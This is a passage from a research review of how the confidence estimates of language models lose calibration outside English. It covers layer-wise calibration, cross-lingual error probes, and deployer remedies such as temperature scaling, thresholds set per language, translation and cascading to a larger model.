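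Math problems gave similar results when the model wrote out its reasoning. With confidence measured from token probabilities, Llama's ECE fell from 43 points at the final layer to 23 at the best layer in French, and from 69 to 9 in Bengali. In English, no earlier layer had a lower ECE than the final one. But when confidence was measured by the gap between the two most likely tokens, an earlier layer was better in English too, by 6 points.

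These math figures look better than they should because the researchers chose the best layer using the same 100 questions per language that they tested it on. Llama's low accuracy on the Bengali problems, only 18%, also makes the Bengali figure look better than it should.

### Combining the better layers

Zhou and colleagues turned this finding into a method called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language, they measure ECE at every layer on a set of questions with known answers, keep the layers that beat the final one, and average those layers' probabilities. If $G_k$ is the set of layers kept for language $k$, the new probabilities are

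$$\mathbf{p}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{\ell \in G_k} \mathbf{p}_\ell$$

LACE doesn't change the model. The table compares it with using one layer for all languages, with averaging one set of layers for all languages, and with isotonic regression, a standard correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured at about that confidence. The results are averaged over languages and come from MMMLU questions that were not used to choose the layers.

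| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4 | 64.1% | 24.4 | 68.3% |
| Final layer with isotonic regression | 20.2 | 63.5% | 9.2 | 68.1% |
| One layer for all languages | 14.3 | 71.4% | 17.6 | 66.7% |
| One set of layers for all languages | 11.8 | 73.9% | 13.1 | 68.6% |
| LACE | 6.0 | 72.9% | 11.4 | 68.4% |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1 | 69.1% | 3.5 | 67.1% |

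For Llama, the rise in AUROC is more informative than the fall in ECE, because a correction that only rescales confidence can lower ECE but can't improve the ranking of answers within a language. LACE raised Llama's AUROC by 9 points, so the earlier layers must contain information about errors that the final layer's probabilities lack. Llama 3.1 70B gained even more, with AUROC rising from 65% to 79%, Brier score improving from 0.221 to 0.158, and ECE falling from 23.5 points to 6.1.

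Aya's AUROC barely changed, and isotonic regression on its final layer gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than LACE alone. A simple correction can fix much of Aya's general overconfidence.

LACE also made calibration in English slightly worse on questions without options. On math, ECE fell from 38 points to 19 in other languages but rose from 15 to 18 in English. On factual questions, it fell from 26 to 21 in other languages but rose from 16 to 18 in English. One likely reason is that the choice of layers depended partly on chance, since these tests had only 100 questions per language for both choosing layers and testing. On MMMLU, only about half of the layers chosen with either 100 or 1,000 questions were chosen with both, while 500 questions gave nearly the same layers as 1,000.

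### Is English-centered training to blame?

Zhou and colleagues think the last layers adapt to English during training, which makes confidence less reliable in other languages. They point out that calibration keeps improving through the last layer only in English, that earlier research found the late-middle layers represent meaning in a way that depends less on language, and that the gap between languages is largest in Llama, whose post-training concentrated on English.

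Aya, a multilingual model, is a problem for this explanation, because its calibration outside English also peaks before the final layer. The eight model families differ in size, training text and design, so a larger gap in Llama could have other causes.

The last layers may change the probabilities simply because they have to turn a meaning into words of a particular language. In Chinese, that could move probability from the letter B to a Chinese word that might open a sentence, even though the model was no less sure of its answer. Llama's very low confidence in Chinese suggests that this happened to some extent.

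To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to post-train copies of one model on different mixes of languages and compare the copies' confidence layer by layer. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they didn't vary the language of the examples or look inside the models. Reading confidence from different layers shows which layers give a better estimate than the final one, but it doesn't show what made the final estimate worse.

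### Words split into more tokens

Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, counted how many tokens the same amount of text took in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Models were less accurate in the languages that needed more tokens. This correlation doesn't show that the tokenizer is the cause, because a shortage of training text in a language tends to make both the tokenizer less efficient and the model less accurate.

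Splitting could distort token-probability confidence directly. Suppose a model is only 20% sure of a name. If the name is a single token, its confidence is 20%. If the tokenizer splits the name into six pieces, the model may give the first piece 20% and each of the others 99%, because the beginning of a name largely determines the rest. The geometric mean is then

$$(0.20 \times 0.99^5)^{1/6} \approx 0.76$$

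and the same guess looks 76% sure. But the effect could also go the other way. Datta and colleagues found that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model spread its probability over far more tokens in Urdu than in English, which lowers token-probability confidence. Neither effect would explain why the numbers that models state in their replies are too high.

### An error signal that languages share

If a model contains information about its own errors, and that information has a similar form in every language, a detector trained in one language should work in others. Kyriakou and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a very simple program that reads a model's hidden states and estimates the chance that its answer is right. The probe takes a weighted average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ of the hidden states from all layers and calculates

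$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{v}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{v}$, $b$ and the layer weights come from training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

They trained it on a model's answers to French questions, each labeled right or wrong, then applied it to five other languages without further training. They chose French so that they could test a closely related language (Spanish) and also English, which dominates most models' training data. The questions came from MKQA and from a version of Global-MMLU without answer options. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with native speakers on 90% of a sample. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, with the hidden states taken at the last token of the answer:

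| Language | MKQA, AUROC | MKQA, ECE | Global-MMLU, AUROC | Global-MMLU, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training language) | 82% | 12 | 78% | 16 |
| Spanish | 82% | 20 | 74% | 21 |
| English | 70% | 22 | 72% | 24 |
| Polish | 73% | 24 | 75% | 27 |
| Russian | 80% | 16 | 72% | 42 |
| Japanese | 64% | 16 | 72% | 31 |

The French probe ranked answers better than chance in every language, so at least part of the signal is shared. It worked as well in Spanish as in French on MKQA and worst in Japanese, which is unrelated to French and uses a different script.

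The researchers then removed layers from the probe's input, a few at a time. Removing middle layers hurt the probe's performance most. Removing later layers sometimes improved its performance in the other languages, probably because those layers contain details specific to French. This fits the layer results of Zhou and colleagues, but the experiment intervened on the probe, not on the model's own confidence.

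In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), Xiao, Chan and colleagues trained probes to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" In models of up to 72 billion parameters, these probes also transferred best across languages in the middle and upper-middle layers. In the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer.

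### Why rankings transfer better than percentages

Across all pairs of languages, Kyriakou and colleagues found that AUROC fell as the languages became less alike, while ECE rose with the difference in the model's accuracy between them. They attribute the fall in AUROC to the different hidden states that a distant language produces, which make it harder for the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. They attribute the rise in ECE to the change in accuracy. When the model is less accurate in a language, it gives fewer right answers than in the probe's training data, so the probe's percentages are too high.

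The second explanation is too small for the worst cases. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, and let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the probe's average confidence on right and wrong answers. The probe's overconfidence is then

$$a\,c_1 + (1-a)\,c_0 - a$$

If accuracy falls by $\delta$ and nothing else changes, mean confidence minus accuracy rises by $\delta(1 - c_1 + c_0)$, where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the probe's mean confidence on right and wrong answers. This is less than $\delta$ if the probe is more confident on right answers. ECE can't rise by more than $\delta$ either. Qwen3's accuracy on Global-MMLU was 27% in French and 22% in Russian, so lower accuracy can explain at most 5 points of the 26-point rise in ECE. With Llama on MKQA, accuracy differed by only 3 points between French and Spanish, but ECE went from 11 to 54.

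A constant shift in the hidden states would explain such cases better. If every hidden state in Russian differs from its French equivalent by the same amount $\mathbf{d}$, the probe calculates

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{d}) + b = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b) + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

Every answer's score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the percentages change. A shift of 2 would turn a confidence of 20% into 65% and one of 50% into 88%.

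Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence for this kind of shift. When they shifted one language's hidden states so that their average matched another language's, their probes transferred much better. With a more flexible adjustment that also rotates and stretches the hidden states, the probes did almost as well as those trained in the target language. Xiao and colleagues tested false premises, not the correctness of answers, so the same adjustment might work less well on the French probe.

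### Error detectors in larger models

Datta and colleagues trained error detectors on models of up to 70 billion parameters, using Global-MMLU and simple questions about capitals, countries and official languages. When they trained and tested a detector in the same language, its performance fell much less outside English than the model's accuracy did. On the capitals questions, Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 86% in English to about 31% in Urdu, while the detector's AUROC fell from 80% to about 71%. Comparing these drops directly makes the detector look better than it is, because an AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. Even so, the detector kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing, while the model kept 36% of its accuracy.

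The signal held up less well on harder questions. In the humanities part of Global-MMLU, Llama 70B's accuracy was about 17 points lower in Bengali than in English, and its detector's AUROC was about 14 points lower.

Detectors trained only on English did badly in other languages. On the capitals questions, their AUROC averaged 80% in English, 62% in German and between 52% and 56% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They may have failed where the French probe succeeded because Datta and colleagues read only the final layer, at the first token of the answer, while the shared signal may be mostly in the middle layers. Their languages also had less training text and mostly used non-Latin scripts. Training one detector on all five languages raised AUROC to between 67% and 72% outside English.

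*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that a detector always lost some performance when moved between English and Arabic, even though it read signals from many layers. The loss was smaller in models built for many languages than in those built mainly for Arabic, which suggests that how much of the signal the two languages share depends on the model's training.

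### Do models lack the signal or fail to express it?

Kyriakou and colleagues also asked Qwen3 to state its confidence from 0 to 100, in the language of the question. The table compares this stated confidence on MKQA with a probe trained in the same language (calculated from the differences they report).

| Language | Accuracy | Stated confidence, AUROC | Stated confidence, ECE | Probe, AUROC | Probe, ECE |
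|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 70% | 64 | 78% | 13 |
| Spanish | 18% | 75% | 59 | 83% | 11 |
| Polish | 16% | 67% | 65 | 82% | 11 |
| Russian | 13% | 72% | 61 | 79% | 11 |
| Japanese | 12% | 67% | 72 | 87% | 7 |

Stated confidence was far too high in every language, including English. The probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did in all five languages, and it did best in Japanese, where the model was least accurate. The probe's low expected calibration error (ECE) is less impressive, because giving every Japanese answer a confidence of 12% would produce an ECE of zero.

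A probe is trained on thousands of graded answers, so it could partly learn which kinds of question the model gets right, for example that dates are easier than names. But the model's token probabilities, which involve no such training, had an AUROC of 79% to 82% in all these languages. So on these questions, Qwen3 had a useful signal of its errors in each language but mostly failed to turn it into an accurate confidence score.

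Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about false premises, on weaker evidence. Qwen2.5 72B correctly handled 56% of the false-premise questions in Malay, and 73% when given a hint that the premise might be false. They take this to mean that the model had the information but underused it. However, the hint adds information, and they report its effect only on questions with a false premise, where a model that rejected more questions of any kind would also have improved.

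In languages with little training text, models seem to lack some of the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Even detectors trained in Bengali lost accuracy on academic questions, and a hint raised the smaller Qwen2.5 7B only from 8% to 12% in Khmer. Expressing this signal better could make stated confidence much more accurate in languages like Japanese and Russian, but in Bengali or Khmer the model would also have to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

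## What can users and deployers do?

A chatbot user can change only the prompt. A deployer, a company or developer that builds a product on a model, can often also get a confidence score for each answer and compare the scores with graded answers. Most deployers can't use LACE, the layer-averaging method of Zhou and colleagues, or the French probe of Kyriakou and colleagues, because both need the model's hidden states, which are available only to people who run the model on their own machines. Label smoothing, which Huang and colleagues tested, requires repeating part of the training.

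Most of the other remedies need less:

| Remedy | Access needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | The prompt | None |
| Asking several times | The prompt | None |
| Translating the question into English | The prompt or a separate translator | None |
| Solved examples in the prompt | The prompt | A few in the user's language |
| Temperature scaling | A confidence score for each answer | A graded set, preferably in several languages |
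| A threshold for each language | A confidence score for each answer | Hundreds of graded answers per language |
| Further training on other languages | The model's weights | About 1,000 or more |
| Passing doubtful questions to a larger model | Two models, and confidence scores from the smaller one | None, except to check that it works |

### Reasoning in English

A user can write a question in Yoruba and ask the model to reason about it in English. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on multiple-choice questions in 22 high- to low-resource languages. It compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, some using the model's probabilities and others only its text. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the uncertainty estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low-resource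 and high-resource languages closed.

Alfarano and colleagues think this means that models largely understand questions in these languages, but their confidence becomes unreliable when they write in them. If so, weak error signals in a language like Bengali may partly result from making the model work in Bengali, and a prompt could recover some of the signal that seemed to be missing.

Better uncertainty estimates don't guarantee better answers, so a deployer should measure accuracy separately. Jirui Qi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they controlled the language a model reasoned in. The loss may be smaller for English, which some models already switch to on their own.

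For measuring confidence, methods based on probabilities worked best in smaller models, and stated confidence worked best in larger ones. This fits the results for Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model whose token probabilities ranked its answers better than its stated confidence did. Using stated confidence for larger models is also convenient for deployers, because companies often don't release the token probabilities of their largest models.

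When a model reasons in English, users who don't read English can't check its reasoning. Suppose a Swahili speaker asks who inherits from a "mjomba", which means a mother's brother. The model might write "uncle" in its reasoning and then apply a rule about a father's brother. The user could spot that mistake if the reasoning were in Swahili, but a user who doesn't read English would see only the final answer and its confidence. A Swahili summary of the reasoning helps only if it includes the mistake. The model also has to express any remaining doubt in Swahili, and readers respond to hedges differently across languages.

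### Asking more than once

A user can also ask the same question in several new conversations and see whether the answers agree. Researchers have turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. As *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) explains, it involves sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating how spread out they are. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

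$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The drawback is that generating the extra answers uses more tokens, especially in languages such as Thai.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends checking an answer elsewhere when confidence is low, and not treating high confidence as a guarantee, partly because repeated answers can share an error. It also reports that equivalent ways of asking for a confidence score can change the same answer's score enough to move it across a threshold. Translating the request changes the score more than rewording it does, so 80% in reply to a Hindi prompt may not mean the same as 80% in reply to an English one.

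### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the correction that Kadavath and colleagues applied to models after RLHF, divides a model's raw scores by a number $T$. When there are two options and the model gives its choice a confidence $c$, the new confidence is

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

To choose $T$, a deployer needs a set of questions with known answers. If $p_i(T)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer of question $i$ at temperature $T$, the best $T$ is the one that minimizes

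$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(T)$$

This loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions in English with 90% confidence each time and gets 75 right. Without a correction ($T = 1$), the loss is 0.65. At $T = 2$ it falls to 0.56, and at $T = 3$ it rises to 0.58. The best temperature is 2, which turns 90% confidence into $3/(3+1) = 75\%$, the model's accuracy.

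If the model is just as confident in Swahili but gets only 60 of the 100 questions right, the English temperature still gives 75%, which is 15 points too high. The correct temperature for Swahili is about 5.4, which turns 90% into 60% and 99% into 70%. A temperature fitted on English answers therefore corrects only the overconfidence common to both languages.

A deployer can also apply the formula for two options to stated confidence by treating "right" and "wrong" as the options. But no positive temperature can turn a confidence above 50% into one below 50%. Qwen3 8B got 12% of the MKQA questions right in Japanese, so its high stated confidence would need a different correction, such as isotonic regression.

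With two options, a temperature only rescales confidence, so it doesn't help a reader see which Swahili answers are wrong.

### Adding other languages to the data

*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a little data in other languages improves calibration. It appeared in a journal in 2026, but its models are old, including mBERT, mT5 and Llama 2. The models first learned to answer questions about supplied passages, using only English examples. On a test in 12 languages, the average ECE of five models was 7 points in English, 14 in Spanish and Chinese, and about 21 in Hindi, Arabic and Thai, so calibration had the most room to improve in the last three.

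The table shows how four versions of mBERT did on the same test.

| Correction | ECE, average of 12 languages | ECE, English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 6.8 |
| Temperature fitted on 10,600 English examples | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Temperature fitted on 3,000 examples in seven languages | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 examples from five languages added to the training data | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The researchers conclude that a small multilingual set works better than a larger English one for fitting the temperature. But for mBERT, the difference was only 0.4 points, and calibration in English got slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from applying a temperature at all, whichever set it was fitted on, probably because mBERT was overconfident in most languages. Adding 1,000 examples to a training set almost 100 times that size helped English as well.

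The seven languages used to fit the temperature were Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Vietnamese. Calibration also improved in other languages, including Swahili and Korean, so a deployer without graded Swahili answers can still get some benefit from graded answers in other languages.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on machine-translated examples. They compared training on 59,574 English examples with training on the same number divided among English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese. For mBERT, the mixture lowered average ECE from 12.2 points to 5.6, but ECE in English, which now had fewer examples, rose from 3.7 to 10.5.

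They report that translated data improved calibration by almost 75%, including in languages they hadn't translated into. Compared with a small English set of 9,929 examples, the mixture with translated data lowered mBERT's ECE by 69%, from 17.8 points to 5.6, but mT5's by only 13%, from 24.1 to 21.0, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

Deployers who can't retrain a model can put solved examples in the prompt. Llama 2 7B was more accurate and better calibrated with two examples in the language of the question than with none. Choosing the examples most similar to the question lowered ECE by more than 10% compared with choosing them at random, and the improvement was clear in Swahili.

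### One threshold for two languages

Many products act on an answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstain or pass the question to a person. Suppose a deployer sets the threshold at 80%, and answers above it are right 80% of the time in English but only 55% in Swahili. The table shows this example with 1,000 questions in each language, 600 of which pass the threshold. Its last row shows what might happen with a higher threshold for Swahili.

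| Language and threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 80% | 600 | 480 | 120 | 400 |
| Swahili, 80% | 600 | 330 | 270 | 400 |
| Swahili, 95% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 800 |

With the same threshold, Swahili speakers get more than twice as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one gains 1, the system scores 120 in English and −480 in Swahili, so it would score higher in Swahili by answering nothing. The higher threshold makes Swahili answers as reliable as English ones, but twice as many people now have to wait for a human.

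Correcting the confidence in each language and then applying one threshold has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language, as long as the correction keeps each language's answers in the same order of confidence. With either method, 400 Swahili speakers lose an automatic answer because the model's confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Swahili.

A shared threshold can also fail in the opposite way, letting through few wrong answers but passing on too many questions. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this in three commercial services that return a probability for each option of a fixed question. The study sent each service 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages and asked which of 59 things the user wanted. The request "hey siri what's the time" got the right option with 98% probability.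 The Swahili version, "hey siri saa ngapi", also got the right option, but with 52% probability.

Only the English request would have passed the study's 90% threshold. Even when a service answered correctly in both languages, the English request passed more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points depending on the service. At most 8.2% of the accepted answers in any language were wrong. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna sent 32% of all Swahili requests to a person even though it had the right answer, compared with 22% in English.

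Some of this caution is appropriate, since the services were less accurate in most other languages. For gpt-6-luna, ECE in other languages was within 1.8 points of English, but the share of requests handled automatically differed by up to 32 points. A deployer who checked only calibration would have missed this difference in service.

The task matters too. When the question was whether one sentence follows from another, 29% of the accepted answers in Urdu were wrong.

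### Setting a threshold for each language

Yao and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each language, aiming for errors in 5% of accepted answers. They set the thresholds on half of the requests and tested them on the other half. The share of requests answered automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language, because the services were better at separating right answers from wrong ones in English.

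The error rates averaged just over 5%, but about half of the thresholds gave error rates above the target on the test half. A threshold that only just meets the target on one sample is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on the next.

A safer method accepts a threshold only if there is at most a 10% chance of seeing so few errors when the true error rate is above 5%. Even with no errors at all, this takes $n$ accepted answers such that

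$$0.95^n \le 0.10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 45$$

One mistake raises the requirement, and only some of the graded answers are above the threshold. With 300 graded answers per language, the method found an acceptable threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's service and 55% for Perplexity's. For gpt-6-luna, it found one in only 18% of trials, even with 500 graded answers. When it found none, the system had to pass every request to a person.

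Grading 500 answers in each of 51 languages adds up to 25,500 answers, and a deployer may have to repeat the work when the model changes. OpenAI's service didn't identify which version of gpt-6-luna was answering, so a deployer could miss such a change.

### Translating questions into English

Translation avoids this work. Yao and colleagues had another model translate every request into English before sending it to the services. The table shows the percentage of requests that passed the 90% threshold.

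| Service | English | Swahili | Swahili, translated | Javanese | Javanese, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59 | 36 | 58 | 27 | 57 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75 | 41 | 72 | 47 | 73 |
| Perplexity Decider | 78 | 48 | 76 | 55 | 76 |

English's advantage shrank to between 0.8 and 1.4 points on requests with correct answers in both languages. Average accuracy in languages other than English rose by 2 to 5 points. With translation, however, errors among accepted answers in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity's service. When every language had to meet the 5% error target, English still led by 7 to 14 points.

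The original requests were in English, so translating the Swahili versions back may have made the task unusually easy. About 18% of the translations matched the English original, but the improvement remained when these were excluded. A stronger check used requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Translating these into English raised accuracy on all three services, by 5 points on gpt-6-luna, 22 on Microsoft's and 10 on Perplexity's. The share of requests above the threshold also rose by 18 to 38 points.

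Translating the instructions into the user's language didn't help. It increased English's advantage from 8 points to 18 on gpt-6-luna and made little difference on the other two services. Developers can therefore leave the list of options in English.

These were short requests, such as setting an alarm, that depend little on culture. For questions about one culture, Xue and colleagues found that confidence was often more reliable in that culture's language, so handling every question in English could make some answers worse.

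### Passing hard questions to a larger model

When a small model has low confidence in its answer, the question can go to a larger model instead of a person. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, pairing a small version with a larger one within the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. All the models were tiny by current standards, with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

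They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. They sent the half of the questions with the smallest gaps to the larger model and compared the result with sending a random half. The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen3 pair, in percent.

| Test | Small model only | Random half to larger model | Least confident half to larger model | Larger model only |
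|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 48.7 | 61.6 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 75.3 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 20.8 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 29.3 |

On reading comprehension, using the larger model for half of the questions gave about two thirds of the improvement from using it for all of them. On topic classification, it gave almost nine tenths. On the academic questions, using confidence to choose which ones to send to the larger model worked no better than choosing at random.

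The small models often gave wrong answers with high confidence on that test. Among the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, Qwen3 got 63% wrong and Llama 3.2 got 86% wrong. The larger models also failed on most of the same questions, so sending them the questions a small model got wrong often didn't help.

The small model runs on every question, which limits the savings. If it costs $s$ per question, the larger one costs $\ell$, and a share $b$ of the questions goes to the larger one, the saving compared with using only the larger model is

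$$1 - b - \frac{s}{\ell}$$

If the small model costs 40% as much as the larger one, passing a quarter of the questions to the larger model saves 35% compared with using it for all of them, and passing on half saves only 10%. Hossen and colleagues measured savings of 28% to 58% in time and 26% to 63% in energy when they passed on a quarter. When they passed on half, they saved 1% to 32% in time, and energy use ranged from 37% lower to slightly higher. The low-confidence questions were sometimes long, and long questions took more time and energy to process.

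When all the questions were ranked together, English questions were the least likely to be passed to the larger model, because the small models tended to be more confident in English. The table gives averages over the three tests and three model families, with the accuracy that resulted when exactly half of the questions in each language were passed on.

| Language | Sent to larger model, one ranking | Accuracy, one ranking | Accuracy, half from each language |
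|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Individual cases were much less even across languages. With Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the share passed on differed by 30 percentage points. Bangla, rather than English, got the least access in three of the nine combinations of test and model family, and Urdu did in one.

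Hossen and colleagues suggest equal quotas across languages, which reduce overall accuracy only slightly. But the quotas would mainly benefit English, where accuracy was already highest, and widen its lead over Urdu from 13.2 to 14.9 points. A deployer who wanted to narrow that lead would have to send the larger model more questions from the languages where it corrects the most mistakes, and identifying those languages requires graded answers in every language.
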